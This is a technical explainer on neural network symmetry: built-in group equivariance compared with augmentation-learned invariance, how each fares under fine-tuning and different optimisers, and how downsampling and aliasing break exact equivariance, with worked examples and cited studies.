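# Equivariance built into neural networks and invariance learned from data augmentation: what survives transfer learning

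## Symmetry in neural networks: built in or learned

In machine learning, a symmetry is a transformation of the input that has a predictable effect on the correct output. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a quarter-turn. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way. A neural network can respect such a symmetry either because its designers chose layers that guarantee it, or because they left the layers unrestricted and trained the network on transformed copies of its data. Engineers often train a finished network further on a new task, which may affect the two kinds of symmetry differently.

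A neural network computes its output in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result. One such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers passed between layers are the network's features. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of error on the training examples.

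### Groups, equivariance and invariance

Four rotations, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, put the pixels of a two-by-two image back on the grid. Performing any two in succession is equivalent to performing one of the four (90 degrees and then 270 is the same as 0), and each can be undone by one of the four. A set of transformations that can be composed and undone in this way is called a group. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the formal definition as four axioms: composing two elements always gives an element of the set, the bracketing of a longer composition doesn't affect the result, one element changes nothing when composed with any other, and every element has an inverse.

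Computing with a group requires matrices. If the image is the list (a, b, c, d), a counterclockwise quarter-turn produces (b, d, a, c), and multiplying the list by a 4 × 4 matrix with a single 1 in each row and 0s elsewhere gives the same result. Applying that matrix twice produces the half-turn, (d, c, b, a). A representation of the group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every transformation g so that the matrices compose as the transformations do: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h).

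One group has many representations because different quantities change differently under the same rotation. When an image rotates, its pixels move to new positions, and an arrow drawn on it changes direction, as described by a 2 × 2 rotation matrix. The label "cat" does not change, so its representation assigns the identity matrix to every rotation.

A function f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way:

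f(ρ₁(g)x) = ρ₂(g)f(x) for every g in the group and every input x.

Here ρ₁ is the representation on inputs and ρ₂ is the one on outputs. Invariance is the special case in which ρ₂(g) is the identity for every g, so that f(ρ₁(g)x) = f(x).

Whether a network should be invariant or equivariant depends on the task. *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues, 2021) works through the standard cases in computer vision. A classifier, which assigns one label to the whole image, should be invariant. A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road or not road, so its output mask must rotate with the image. In object detection, the class probabilities at each pixel move with the image but keep their values, while the arrows that mark out the box around an object must also rotate.

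Ordinary layers do not automatically have these properties. Lippmann and Hamprecht give a short counterexample. A half-turn sends the vector (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which the ReLU maps to (0, 0). Applying the ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and the half-turn then gives (−1, −1). On pixel values, the ReLU is equivariant to quarter-turns because they only move the values around. Whether a layer is equivariant therefore depends on the representation as well as on the layer.

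### Two routes to a symmetric network

The familiar example of built-in symmetry is the ordinary convolution, the standard layer of image-recognition networks. It slides a small filter, say of 3 × 3 weights, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Because of this weight sharing, shifting the image by a pixel shifts the output by a pixel, whatever the values of the nine weights, apart from effects at the border. Weight sharing also reduces the number of weights to nine, from the 614,656 that an unrestricted layer would need to map one 28 × 28 grid to another.

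Convolution is not generally equivariant to rotation. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, show that applying a filter to a rotated image is the same as applying an oppositely rotated filter to the original image and then rotating the result. Equivariance would require the two filters to be the same, and they generally differ. Cohen and Welling also note that if an ordinary network learns rotated copies of the same filter, its stack of outputs is equivariant as a whole, although no single output map is. This learned symmetry would last only as long as the copies stayed matched.

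The two routes can be compared using a single layer that computes one score from the four-pixel image, s = w₁a + w₂b + w₃c + w₄d. After the quarter-turn, the score becomes w₁b + w₂d + w₃a + w₄c. The two scores agree for every possible image only if all four weights are equal. A designer can therefore build in invariance by using one weight instead of four, s = w(a + b + c + d), which makes the score invariant for every value of w.

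In the four-dimensional space of weight settings, the settings with equal weights form a line. For a general network, the corresponding set is the equivariant subspace E, which contains all the weight settings whose layers commute with the group. A layer commutes with the group if applying a transformation before the layer gives the same result as applying it after. Built-in symmetry confines the network to E. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) note in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* that such layers are equivariant regardless of the learned values, so the network remains exactly equivariant throughout training.

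The toy layer discards more than orientation, though. It computes total brightness, so it cannot distinguish a bright diagonal from a bright edge, even though no quarter-turn maps one to the other. Cohen and Welling note that, in general, invariant features cannot show whether the parts of an object are in the right spatial relation. Designers who build in a symmetry therefore tend to keep the features equivariant through most of the network and discard orientation only near the output.

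The second route is data augmentation. During training, a program applies a random transformation from the group to each input, changes the label to match if necessary (a segmentation mask must be rotated with its image, for example, but the label "cat" stays the same), and trains the network on the resulting pair. In the toy layer, all four weights remain free, and augmentation only favours nearly equal values. Since the architecture does not change, the method works with any network and any group. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that the resulting symmetry is approximate and not guaranteed, and that it may fail on inputs unlike the training data.

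How much augmentation a network needs depends on the symmetry. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer on three-dimensional point clouds and varied the number of transformed copies per sample. (A Transformer is a network that updates each element's features using a weighted average over all the elements, a step called attention.) On ModelNet10, a collection of shapes in ten categories, a few copies were enough for shifts and changes of scale. Rotations required more, and combinations of shifts and rotations were harder than either alone. For transformations that distort angles, accuracy remained lower even with many copies. The same network was exactly equivariant to reordering the points, because its architecture treats them all alike. Since one network can have some symmetries built in and learn others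 from data, it is more useful to ask which symmetries are built in than whether the network is "equivariant".

### From group convolution to AlphaFold 3

Researchers had found learned symmetry in neural networks before anyone tried to build rotational symmetry into deep networks on a large scale. Cohen and Welling cite 2015 work by Lenc and Vedaldi, who found that AlexNet, an early image classifier, had learned features equivariant to flips, scaling and rotation. Cohen and Welling introduced the group convolution, which extends weight sharing from shifts to other transformations, such as quarter-turns and reflections. Their networks reached an error of 2.28% on a benchmark of rotated handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the error was 6.46% without augmentation and 4.19% with it. All three were the best results at the time, and the CIFAR10 results show that researchers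 have combined built-in symmetry with augmentation from the start.

AlphaFold 2, a system from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's structure module, which has built-in symmetry. The module gives each amino acid its own coordinate frame, that is, a position and an orientation in space. An operation called invariant point attention compares points that the network places relative to these frames, and its result does not change when the whole protein turns or shifts. The module then moves each frame by an amount expressed in that frame's own coordinates, which makes the update equivariant. At CASP14, a blind test of prediction methods, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next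 best method.

AlphaFold 3 extends structure prediction to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and ions, and it drops this machinery. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the structure module with a diffusion module, a network that learns to recover true atom positions from randomly disturbed ones, in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The diffusion module works on raw coordinates "without rotational frames or any equivariant processing". They found that the architecture did not need to be invariant or equivariant to rotations and shifts of the whole molecule, and left out both properties for simplicity.

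AlphaFold 3 uses data augmentation in place of built-in equivariance. The paper's diagram of the diffusion module includes a random rotation and translation, and in initial training each structure in a batch supplies 48 samples to the module. Soh (2026), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, a Princeton course presentation named after the paper, explains that each sample has its own random rotation, translation and noise.

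AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without built-in rotational symmetry. It predicts protein complexes more accurately than AlphaFold 2, but the two systems also differ in training data, in how they handle evolutionary information and in how they generate a structure. Comparing them therefore does not measure how much the symmetry contributed to accuracy, or how exactly AlphaFold 3 reproduces it. Abramson and colleagues report more directly that removing most of the structure module's complexity from AlphaFold 2 had only a modest effect on accuracy.

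Many groups have since made the same choice, and there are practical reasons for it. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that equivariant layers often run slower on current hardware and need more careful tuning. They find the evidence on accuracy conflicting. In some comparisons, networks with built-in symmetry improved faster as the data grew, while augmentation did better when data were scarce. This is roughly the reverse of the usual argument that building in a symmetry saves data. Lippmann and Hamprecht don't recommend either approach for all cases.

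### Transfer learning and the question it raises

The discussion so far covers networks trained once, for one task. Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one task for another, usually one with less data. The first round of training is called pretraining, and the reuse that follows takes three main forms.

In the most cautious form of transfer learning, engineers freeze the pretrained weights and train only a new output layer on the existing features. In *Zatom-1*, Morehead, Cretu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a Transformer to generate molecules and materials, with random rotations as augmentation, then froze it and trained several new layers, rather than one, on its features to predict chemical properties. Freezing preserves whatever symmetry the features have, exact or approximate. If the features are invariant, the output is invariant too, because the new layer receives the same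 numbers for an input and its rotated copy. If the features are only equivariant, an unrestricted new layer can break the symmetry of the output.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. This gives the network the most freedom to fit the new task, but the procedure itself does nothing to preserve a learned symmetry.

Adapters are a compromise between freezing a pretrained network and fine-tuning all of it. They keep the pretrained weights frozen and add a small trainable part. In LoRA, the common low-rank form, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and an inner width of 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of the million in full fine-tuning. The network's effective weights are the sum of the frozen weights and the addition, so they still change during training.

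Suppose augmentation has brought the four-pixel layer's free weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and fine-tuning begins with an upright image in which only the top-left pixel is bright. The gradient, which sets the direction of the training step, is proportional to the pixel values, so only w₁ moves, say to 0.6. The image's score now depends on its orientation. With a single shared weight w, the same image changes the weight for all four pixels at once, so the score stays invariant.

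The toy example does not settle how real networks, with millions of weights or more, behave. Fine-tuning may change the weights so little, or in such directions, that most of a learned symmetry remains. Augmentation during fine-tuning can also teach the symmetry again. *3D-GSRD* (2025) applies random rotations to molecules both in pretraining, where the predictions must rotate with the molecule, and in fine-tuning, where the predicted property must stay the same. Results from this procedure cannot show whether the symmetry learned in pretraining would have survived fine-tuning without further rotations.

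Preserving a symmetry through transfer is not always desirable, because the new task may not share it. For example, a network that is invariant to half-turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9. Built-in symmetry is guaranteed for all values of the restricted layers' weights, but the guarantee does not extend to an unrestricted adapter or output layer added later.

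## How group convolution keeps its symmetry under every weight update

In a network with built-in rotational symmetry, rotating the input of any layer rotates its output. Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, notes that a composition of equivariant operations is itself equivariant, so to check the whole network it is enough to check one layer of each type. Cohen and Welling did this for the group p4, which contains all combinations of quarter-turns and whole-pixel shifts.

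### Lifting an image onto the group

Cohen and Welling treat an image as a function f that assigns a short list of numbers, one per colour channel, to each point of the pixel grid. A transformation g moves the image according to the rule

[L_g f](x) = f(g⁻¹x).

To find the value of the moved image at x, one looks up the original image at the point that g carries to x.

The first layer of a group-equivariant network turns its filter ψ as well as sliding it across the image. It records one number for every combination of position and orientation:

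[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y Σ_k f_k(y) ψ_k(g⁻¹y).

Here y runs over the pixels and k over the channels. The input is a function on the pixel grid, but the output is a function on the group, because it has one value for each transformation g. For p4, the output has four planes, one for each orientation of the filter. This step is called lifting.

The four-pixel image (a, b, c, d) from the previous section shows what lifting does with the four rotations alone, without shifts. Take the filter (3, 1, 0, 0), which weights the top-left pixel by 3 and the top-right pixel by 1. Its three rotated copies are (1, 0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 0, 1). On the image (5, 2, 1, 0), the four filters give the scores 17, 8, 1 and 6. A counterclockwise quarter-turn changes the image to (2, 0, 5, 1), and the scores become 6, 17, 8 and 1. These are the same four numbers, each moved one place along, and how they move depends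 only on the rotation.

From the second layer onwards the input is already a function on the group, so the filter must be one too:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h Σ_k f_k(h) ψ_k(g⁻¹h),

where h runs over the whole group. A 3 × 3 filter now has 36 weights per input channel instead of 9, because it needs a weight for each relative orientation as well as each relative position. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters in their p4 networks to keep the total number of weights about the same. When the input image makes a quarter-turn, each of the four planes in a feature map turns with it and also moves into the next plane's place.

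### The proof by substitution

Cohen and Welling prove equivariance for the later layers by transforming the input by some u and rearranging the sum until u acts on the output instead. The steps below omit the sum over channels, which doesn't affect the proof.

1. By the definition of L_u, the layer's output on the transformed input is [[L_u f] ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h).
2. Substitute uh for h. As h runs over the group, so does uh, so the sum has the same terms in a different order: Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹uh).
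3. The inverse of a product is the product of the inverses in reverse order, so g⁻¹u = (u⁻¹g)⁻¹, and the sum is Σ_h f(h) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h).
4. This is the layer's formula evaluated at u⁻¹g instead of g, that is, [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g), which by the definition of L_u is [L_u[f ⋆ ψ]](g).

The second step is the important one, and it relies on the group axioms. Because u has an inverse in the group, multiplying by u reaches every element exactly once. The proof doesn't depend on the values of ψ, so it holds whether the filter is random, trained or halfway through fine-tuning.

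For the first layer, the same substitution applies to the pixels, with uy in place of y. It works only if u maps the pixel grid onto itself. Quarter-turns and whole-pixel shifts do, at least on an unbounded grid, but a rotation by 30 degrees puts most pixels between grid points, which can cause aliasing.

The program stores one copy of each filter. On every pass, it produces the rotated copies by rearranging the stored entries, then runs an ordinary convolution with the enlarged set of filters. Training changes only the stored copy, so the rotated copies still match it after every weight update.

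### Nonlinearities, biases and pooling

Pointwise nonlinearities such as the ReLU are equivariant here, as they are on pixel values, because the group only moves the values around. Features that are themselves vectors need a different kind of nonlinearity. Esteves describes a common one, in which the network computes an extra rotation-invariant number for each vector, squashes it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the vector by it. This changes the vector's length but not its direction, so the operation commutes with rotation.

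Biases and batch normalisation must also preserve the symmetry. Layers usually add a bias, a trainable constant, to each feature map. Cohen and Welling allow one bias per group feature map. A separate bias for each of the four orientation planes would make the layer treat the orientations differently and break the symmetry. Batch normalisation, which rescales features to a standard range, likewise needs a single trainable scale and offset per group feature map.

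Max pooling replaces each neighbourhood of values with its maximum. It is equivariant as long as the network keeps a result for every element of the group. Most networks also subsample the results, for example by keeping every second pixel. Equivariance then holds only for a subgroup, which includes all four rotations but only shifts by even numbers of pixels.

Near the output, the network can take the maximum over all four orientations at each position. In the four-pixel example, the maximum is 17 both before and after the turn, so the result is invariant. The maximum also keeps information that the previous section's total-brightness layer discarded. With the filter (3, 1, 0, 0), a bright diagonal (1, 0, 0, 1) gives the scores 3, 1, 3 and 1, and a bright edge (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 4, 1, 0 and 3. Both sets add up to 8, but their maxima are 3 and 4, so the network can distinguish the two patterns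 however the image is turned.

Cohen and Welling used the rotated-digit benchmark to test when a network should discard orientation. An ordinary convolutional network had an error of 5.03%. Replacing its layers with p4 convolutions and taking the maximum over orientations after every layer reduced the error to 3.21%. Keeping the orientations until after the last convolution reduced it further, to the 2.28% reported earlier. Both p4 networks pooled over orientation at some point, so the difference between 3.21% and 2.28% comes from becoming invariant too early.

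### The equivariant subspace

Group convolution is an instance of something more general. A linear layer with weight matrix W is equivariant if

Wρ₁(g) = ρ₂(g)W for every g in the group.

This condition is linear in W, so sums and multiples of solutions are also solutions, and the solutions form a subspace of the space of all weight matrices. The subspaces for all the layers together make up the equivariant subspace E. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) states the corresponding condition for convolution filters in the plane, k(gx) = ρ₂(g)k(x)ρ₁(g⁻¹), which determines the filter's value at a rotated point from its value at the original point. This condition is also linear, so a designer can find a basis of the solutions and build the layer from it.

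Explicit bases are available for common groups. *Bases of Steerable Kernels for Equivariant CNNs* (Garbarz, 2026) derives them by solving a simpler condition at one point, then using the equation above to extend the solution to every other point the group can reach from there.

For one broad class of networks, this subspace contains only group convolutions. Esteves presents a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi for features that are functions on a group, or on a space such as the sphere where the group can move any point to any other. A linear map between two such sets of features is equivariant if and only if it is a group convolution in a suitably general sense.

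Once a basis B₁, …, B_m is available, the program writes the weights as

W = c₁B₁ + c₂B₂ + … + c_mB_m

and trains only the coefficients c. The basis matrices stay fixed. Whatever values the coefficients take, W is a combination of elements of E and so lies in E. It does not matter how the training program arrived at the new coefficients. They may come from a gradient computed on a handful of unrepresentative images, from an optimiser with momentum, or from weight decay, which shrinks the coefficients a little at each step. Adding random noise to them would also leave W in E. Nor does the training data have to be symmetric: fine-tuning on upright images alone cannot move the weights out of E.

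Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, write this out for gradient flow, the idealised version of training in which the steps are infinitely small. If B is the linear map that turns coefficients into weights, and R(W) is the loss, the weights move according to

dW/dt = −BBᵀ∇R(W).

The gradient ∇R(W) may point anywhere in the space of weight matrices. Multiplying it by Bᵀ extracts the part that affects the coefficients, and multiplying by B turns that part back into a change of weights, which lies in E. Nordenfors and colleagues also assume that the nonlinearities are equivariant, since an unsuitable nonlinearity would break the network's symmetry even if all its linear layers were in E.

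### A two-element example

The smallest case has a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and a group with two elements: leaving the two numbers alone and swapping them. Multiplying a 2 × 2 matrix by the swap matrix on the right exchanges its columns, and multiplying on the left exchanges its rows. The results agree only if the two diagonal entries are equal and the two off-diagonal entries are equal. The matrices that commute with the swap therefore have the form

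[[a, b], [b, a]],

where each inner bracket is a row. They form a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space of 2 × 2 matrices.

If a = 2 and b = 1, a batch of training examples might give the gradient [[0.3, −0.1], [0.5, 0.2]], with one number for each matrix entry. This gradient does not have the symmetric form. With a step size of 1, the two ways of storing the matrix lead to different results.

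| | Tied weights (two coefficients) | Untied weights (four entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] |
| Gradient used | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for a; −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 for b | each entry's own |
| After one step | [[1.5, 0.6], [0.6, 1.5]] | [[1.7, 1.1], [0.5, 1.8]] |
| Commutes with the swap | yes | no |

Each coefficient in the tied matrix controls two entries, so by the chain rule its gradient is the sum of those entries' gradients. Both matrices start out exactly equivariant, but after one update only the tied matrix still is. It maps the input (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.6) and the swapped input (0, 1) to (0.6, 1.5), as the symmetry requires. The untied matrix maps the same two inputs to (1.7, 0.5) and (1.1, 1.8), which are not swapped versions of each other.

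The tied step is twice what remains of the untied step after its asymmetric part is removed. Removing that part averages the paired gradients, which gives 0.25 and 0.2, while the tied step gives 0.5 and 0.4. The step doubles because each basis matrix here contains two 1s. Nordenfors and colleagues note that the two procedures coincide if the basis matrices have unit length and are at right angles to each other. The choice of basis can therefore change how training proceeds inside E, but the weights stay in E whichever basis is used.

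### Whether the optimiser matters

Most networks are trained with alternatives to plain gradient descent. The most widely used, Adam, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so the first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. In the swap example, a first Adam step of size 0.1 would take the tied coefficients to a = 1.9 and b = 0.9, and the matrix would still commute with the swap. The untied matrix would become [[1.9, 1.1], [0.9, 1.9]], which does not commute with it.

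Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, give a reason to be wary of Adam where symmetry matters. They require an optimiser's update to transform in the same way as the gradient, so that changing the basis for the weights changes the description of the step but not the step itself. Adam does not meet this requirement. Suppose two weights have the gradient (1, 0), so that Adam's first step moves only the first weight. In a basis turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is about (0.71, 0.71), and Adam moves both weights by as much as it moved the first weight before, which makes the step 1.4 times as long. Plain gradient descent gives the same step in both bases.

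Lau and Su consider symmetries in the weights of language models. An ordinary weight matrix should allow its input and output bases to be rotated. In the tables that convert words to features and features to word scores, the rows can also be reordered along with the vocabulary. They take the same approach to SwiGLU gated layers, whose internal units can be reordered, and to the routers that send each word to one of several expert subnetworks. Their experiments measure language-modelling loss. In one model of about a billion weights, replacing the AdamW version of Adam on the two vocabulary tables reduced the final loss from 2.7562 to 2.7160.

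Lau and Su state that they impose equivariance on the optimiser's update and not on the architecture, so none of this concerns whether a network's output follows a rotation of its input. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) applies the warning to equivariant networks and asks whether Adam could push the weights out of E one step at a time. No optimiser can do so if the program stores the weights as coefficients of a basis of E, but any optimiser can if the program stores a full matrix that merely starts in E.

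Wang tested this with a layer acting on two three-dimensional vectors. A full matrix for this layer has 36 entries, whereas an equivariant one needs only four numbers, which determine how the two vectors are mixed. The target was itself equivariant, and the training labels were slightly noisy. How the weights were stored mattered far more than the optimiser. After training, the four-number version was at distance 0 from E with both Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent. The full matrix, also initialised in E, had drifted to a distance of 0.015 with Adam and 0.0052 with gradient descent. Adam drifted about three times as far, as one would expect from Lau and Su, but gradient descent also lost the exact symmetry.

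An engineer can export a group convolution as an ordinary convolution by writing out all its rotated filters, and the exported network computes exactly the same function. But the rotated copies are now separate weights, so fine-tuning the exported network is no longer guaranteed to preserve its equivariance.

### Measurements on trained networks

Wang's single-author study is small and was run on a laptop, but it directly measures whether built-in symmetry survives training. The networks are world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. An encoder e turns the observed state s into features, and a predictor F estimates the features of the next state s′ from the current state and the action. Most of the equivariant layers treat features as a list of vectors and use trainable weights to mix whole vectors, never their x, y and z components, so rotating all the input vectors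 rotates all the output vectors. The nonlinearities are equivariant whatever values their own trainable weights take.

To measure the symmetry, Wang rotated the state and the action, ran the network, and compared the output with the rotated output for the original input. The residual is the largest difference in any output number across the test examples. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block across a table, the median residual after training was 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ over five runs, and the first run had a residual of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. An unrestricted network with about four and a half times as many weights, trained on the same data, had a median of 5.0. For three-dimensional point clouds, the median was 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for the equivariant network and 4.9 for the unrestricted one.

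In a separate test on point clouds, Wang trained the equivariant network with three optimisers. The residuals were 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ with a combination of Muon and AdamW, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ with Adam alone and 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ with stochastic gradient descent, and training changed none of them. An unrestricted network trained with Adam reached 0.665. The small residuals are numerical, and Wang traces those for point clouds mainly to constants in the software library. A shallower network in double precision, trained on recorded robot movements, had a residual of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

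Wang also proves that an equivariant world model makes equally large errors in every orientation. The error measure is a ratio,

Σ‖F(s, a) − e(s′)‖² / Σ‖e(s′) − e(s)‖²,

where a is the action. A value of 1 means that the network does no better than predicting no change. Now rotate the whole scene and the action by g. Because the encoder and predictor are equivariant, both the prediction F(s, a) and the target e(s′) are multiplied by the same matrix ρ(g), and so is their difference. This matrix is an isometry, which means that it preserves lengths, so every term in the numerator stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the denominator. The ratio is therefore identical for every rotation and, once again, for every value of the weights. The proof also needs the world itself to share the symmetry, since otherwise the rotated scene would not develop as the rotated original did.

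Wang trained networks on a limited range of orientations and tested them on others. On point clouds, the equivariant network's error was 0.228 in every orientation, while the unrestricted network's error rose from 0.307 in the familiar orientations to 5.28 in the worst unfamiliar one. On the robot recordings, the two networks had similar errors in the original orientations (0.003 and 0.004). Under random rotations, the unrestricted network's error grew about elevenfold and the equivariant network's didn't change.

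These comparisons slightly overstate the advantage of built-in symmetry, because the unrestricted networks were trained without rotated copies. When Wang trained them with augmentation over the whole group, the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar error fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, so augmentation removed most of the practical gap but not all of it. Wang also points out that the constant error of the equivariant networks is not independent evidence for the theorem, because the theorem guarantees it. Measuring it mainly checks that the code has no mistakes. The measurements come from training on a single task. Extending them to fine-tuning relies on the algebra, which seems safe because no step of it involves the task.

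### What fine-tuning can still destroy

The guarantee covers how the outputs for an input and its transformed copies are related, but not whether any of those outputs are correct. With 512 training examples, Wang's equivariant network had an error of 0.43 on point clouds in every orientation, while the unrestricted network had an error of 0.22 in the orientations it had seen.

The weights of the 2 × 2 matrix can change a lot without leaving E. Suppose the original task required a = 2 and b = 1, so that the correct output for (1, 0) was (2, 1). After the single tied step above, the output is (1.5, 0.6), which is wrong for the original task, but the layer is still exactly symmetric. If fine-tuning continued until a and b were both 1, both outputs would equal the sum of the two inputs. The difference between the inputs would be lost, and no later layer could recover it. With a = b = 0, the layer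 would output only zeros and still be symmetric. Fine-tuning can likewise change a group convolution's stored filter to any values without breaking its symmetry.

A new task that lacks the symmetry creates the opposite problem, because the weights cannot leave E even when they should. Wang examined this by adding a term to the point-cloud dynamics that acts along one fixed direction in the room. As the term grew to its largest setting, the equivariant network's error over all orientations rose from 0.438 to 0.836. The unrestricted network's error fell from 2.25 to 0.94, because it could learn the added term without seeing every orientation. The equivariant network's error was still slightly lower, but part of it was now impossible to remove by training.

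Software around the network can also break the symmetry of the whole system, as unrestricted adapters can. Wang connected the PushT models to a planner, a search procedure that picks actions by trying them out in the model, and ran 48 tasks in familiar and rotated versions. With a planner that respected rotations, the equivariant model's final error in the block's angle was the same in both versions to within 0.00005 degrees. With a planner that limited actions to a square range, which is symmetric only under quarter-turns, the error on individual tasks differed by up to 34 degrees, although the model was as equivariant as before.

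## Where sampling and image borders break a built-in symmetry

The proof that group convolution is equivariant assumes an unbounded pixel grid and transformations that map this grid onto itself. Practical networks process finite images, shrink them between layers, and receive inputs that may be shifted by half a pixel or rotated by 10 degrees. Many networks called equivariant are therefore only approximately so. The size of the error usually depends on the weights, so further training during transfer learning can change it.

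### Downsampling

Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by pooling or by using a stride, where the filter moves two or more pixels at a time. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows how this can break shift equivariance, using the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over successive pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one pixel, with the last value wrapping round to the front, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of the first output.

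After a network halves the image resolution once, equivariance is exact only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further halving doubles that step. Zhang examined a VGG network, a plain stack of convolutions with five pooling layers. After the fifth, equivariance was guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, the full width of the images.

Subsampling can also break equivariance to quarter-turns. Suppose 2 × 2 pooling windows start at the top left of a 5 × 5 image. They leave out the rightmost column and the bottom row, and after a quarter-turn they leave out different parts of the picture. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, prove that exact equivariance requires

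(i − k) mod s = 0

in every layer, where i is the width of the square input, k the width of the window and s the stride. They then trained a small group-convolutional network, with k = 3 and s = 2, to tell an image from its quarter-turned copy. An invariant network cannot do this. Theirs did it perfectly on a 32-pixel image and failed on a 33-pixel one.

Networks can learn to exploit this gap even when the task doesn't require it. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a p4 version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the photographs of ImageNet. In the network's last stage, the equivariance error rose during training above its level at random initialisation. It also rose on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images with no natural upright orientation, and the researchers could not explain why.

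On CIFAR10, the approximately equivariant network was more accurate than an exactly equivariant one on upright test images (94.80% against 93.41%), but much less accurate when results were averaged over all four orientations (79.19% against 93.41%). An ordinary convolutional network averaged 52.68% over the four orientations, so approximate equivariance still helped a good deal.

### The aliasing formula

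A row of pixels can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency n, the number of cycles across the image. A grid with f_s samples can represent only frequencies below f_s/2. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give the frequency at which a wave appears after sampling:

Alias(n) = n mod f_s, if this is below f_s/2;
Alias(n) = (n mod f_s) − f_s, if n mod f_s is above f_s/2.

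Suppose a layer keeps every second value of a 16-pixel row, so that f_s = 8 and the limit is 4. A wave with three cycles keeps its frequency. A wave with six cycles is above the limit, so it appears at 6 − 8 = −2. The eight remaining samples look like a wave with two cycles, and the minus sign means that this false wave moves in the opposite direction to the original. If the original row shifts right by one pixel, or 1/16 of its width, the false wave shifts left by 3/16 of the width.

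Theorem 1 of Gruver and colleagues gives the resulting error for a shift in the direction v = (v_x, v_y):

‖L_v(A)(h)‖² = (2π)² Σ H_nm² [v_x²(Alias(n) − n)² + v_y²(Alias(m) − m)²].

Here h is the image, A is the aliasing operation, and H_nm is the strength of the wave with n cycles across and m cycles down. L_v is the Lie derivative, the rate at which the operation departs from equivariance as the shift begins. For a single wave with n = 6, m = 0 and strength 1, shifted horizontally so that v = (1, 0), the right-hand side is (2π)² × (−2 − 6)², or about 2,527. Its square root is about 50 per image width, so a shift by a hundredth of the width produces an error of about 0.5, half the wave's strength. The three-cycle wave adds nothing to the error.

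The proof shifts the image by a small amount t, applies the aliasing and shifts the result back. In one dimension, the first shift multiplies the wave's coefficient H_n by e^(−2πitvn), and the shift back multiplies it by e^(2πitv·Alias(n)). The derivative at t = 0 is 2πiv(Alias(n) − n)H_n. Squaring its magnitude and summing over frequencies gives the theorem, provided that only one wave aliases to each frequency, as when a one-dimensional signal is halved. In two dimensions, several waves can alias to the same frequency. For example, (6, 3) and (6, −5) both become (−2, 3). They may then reinforce or cancel each other, which the formula does not account for.

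The aliasing operation has no weights, but H_nm describes features that the earlier layers computed. If the filters in those layers remove fine detail, little remains to be aliased. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) points out that convolutional layers can in principle remove this detail without any special design. Fine-tuning can then change the filters so that they no longer remove it.

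### Nonlinearities, arbitrary angles and rounding

Pointwise nonlinearities are exactly equivariant to whole-pixel shifts and quarter-turns, but they create new frequencies. Squaring a wave with three cycles produces one with six, which appears as a false two-cycle wave on an eight-sample grid. The sharp corner in the ReLU creates arbitrarily high frequencies. Gruver and colleagues traced the equivariance error layer by layer and found that downsampling and nonlinearities caused much of it in convolutional networks. In a ResNet-50, the breakdown of this error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which suggests that aliasing is the common cause.

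Adding more rotations to the group does not remove the errors caused by the pixel grid. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) tested a layer built for 16 rotations, spaced 22.5 degrees apart. Its features matched exactly at the four quarter-turns but not at 22.5 degrees, although that rotation belongs to the group. Some of the mismatch comes from rotating the input image, because a 22.5-degree rotation requires interpolating between pixels, which loses detail. Measured by a similarity index, the features changed 2.8 times as much as the raw pixels.

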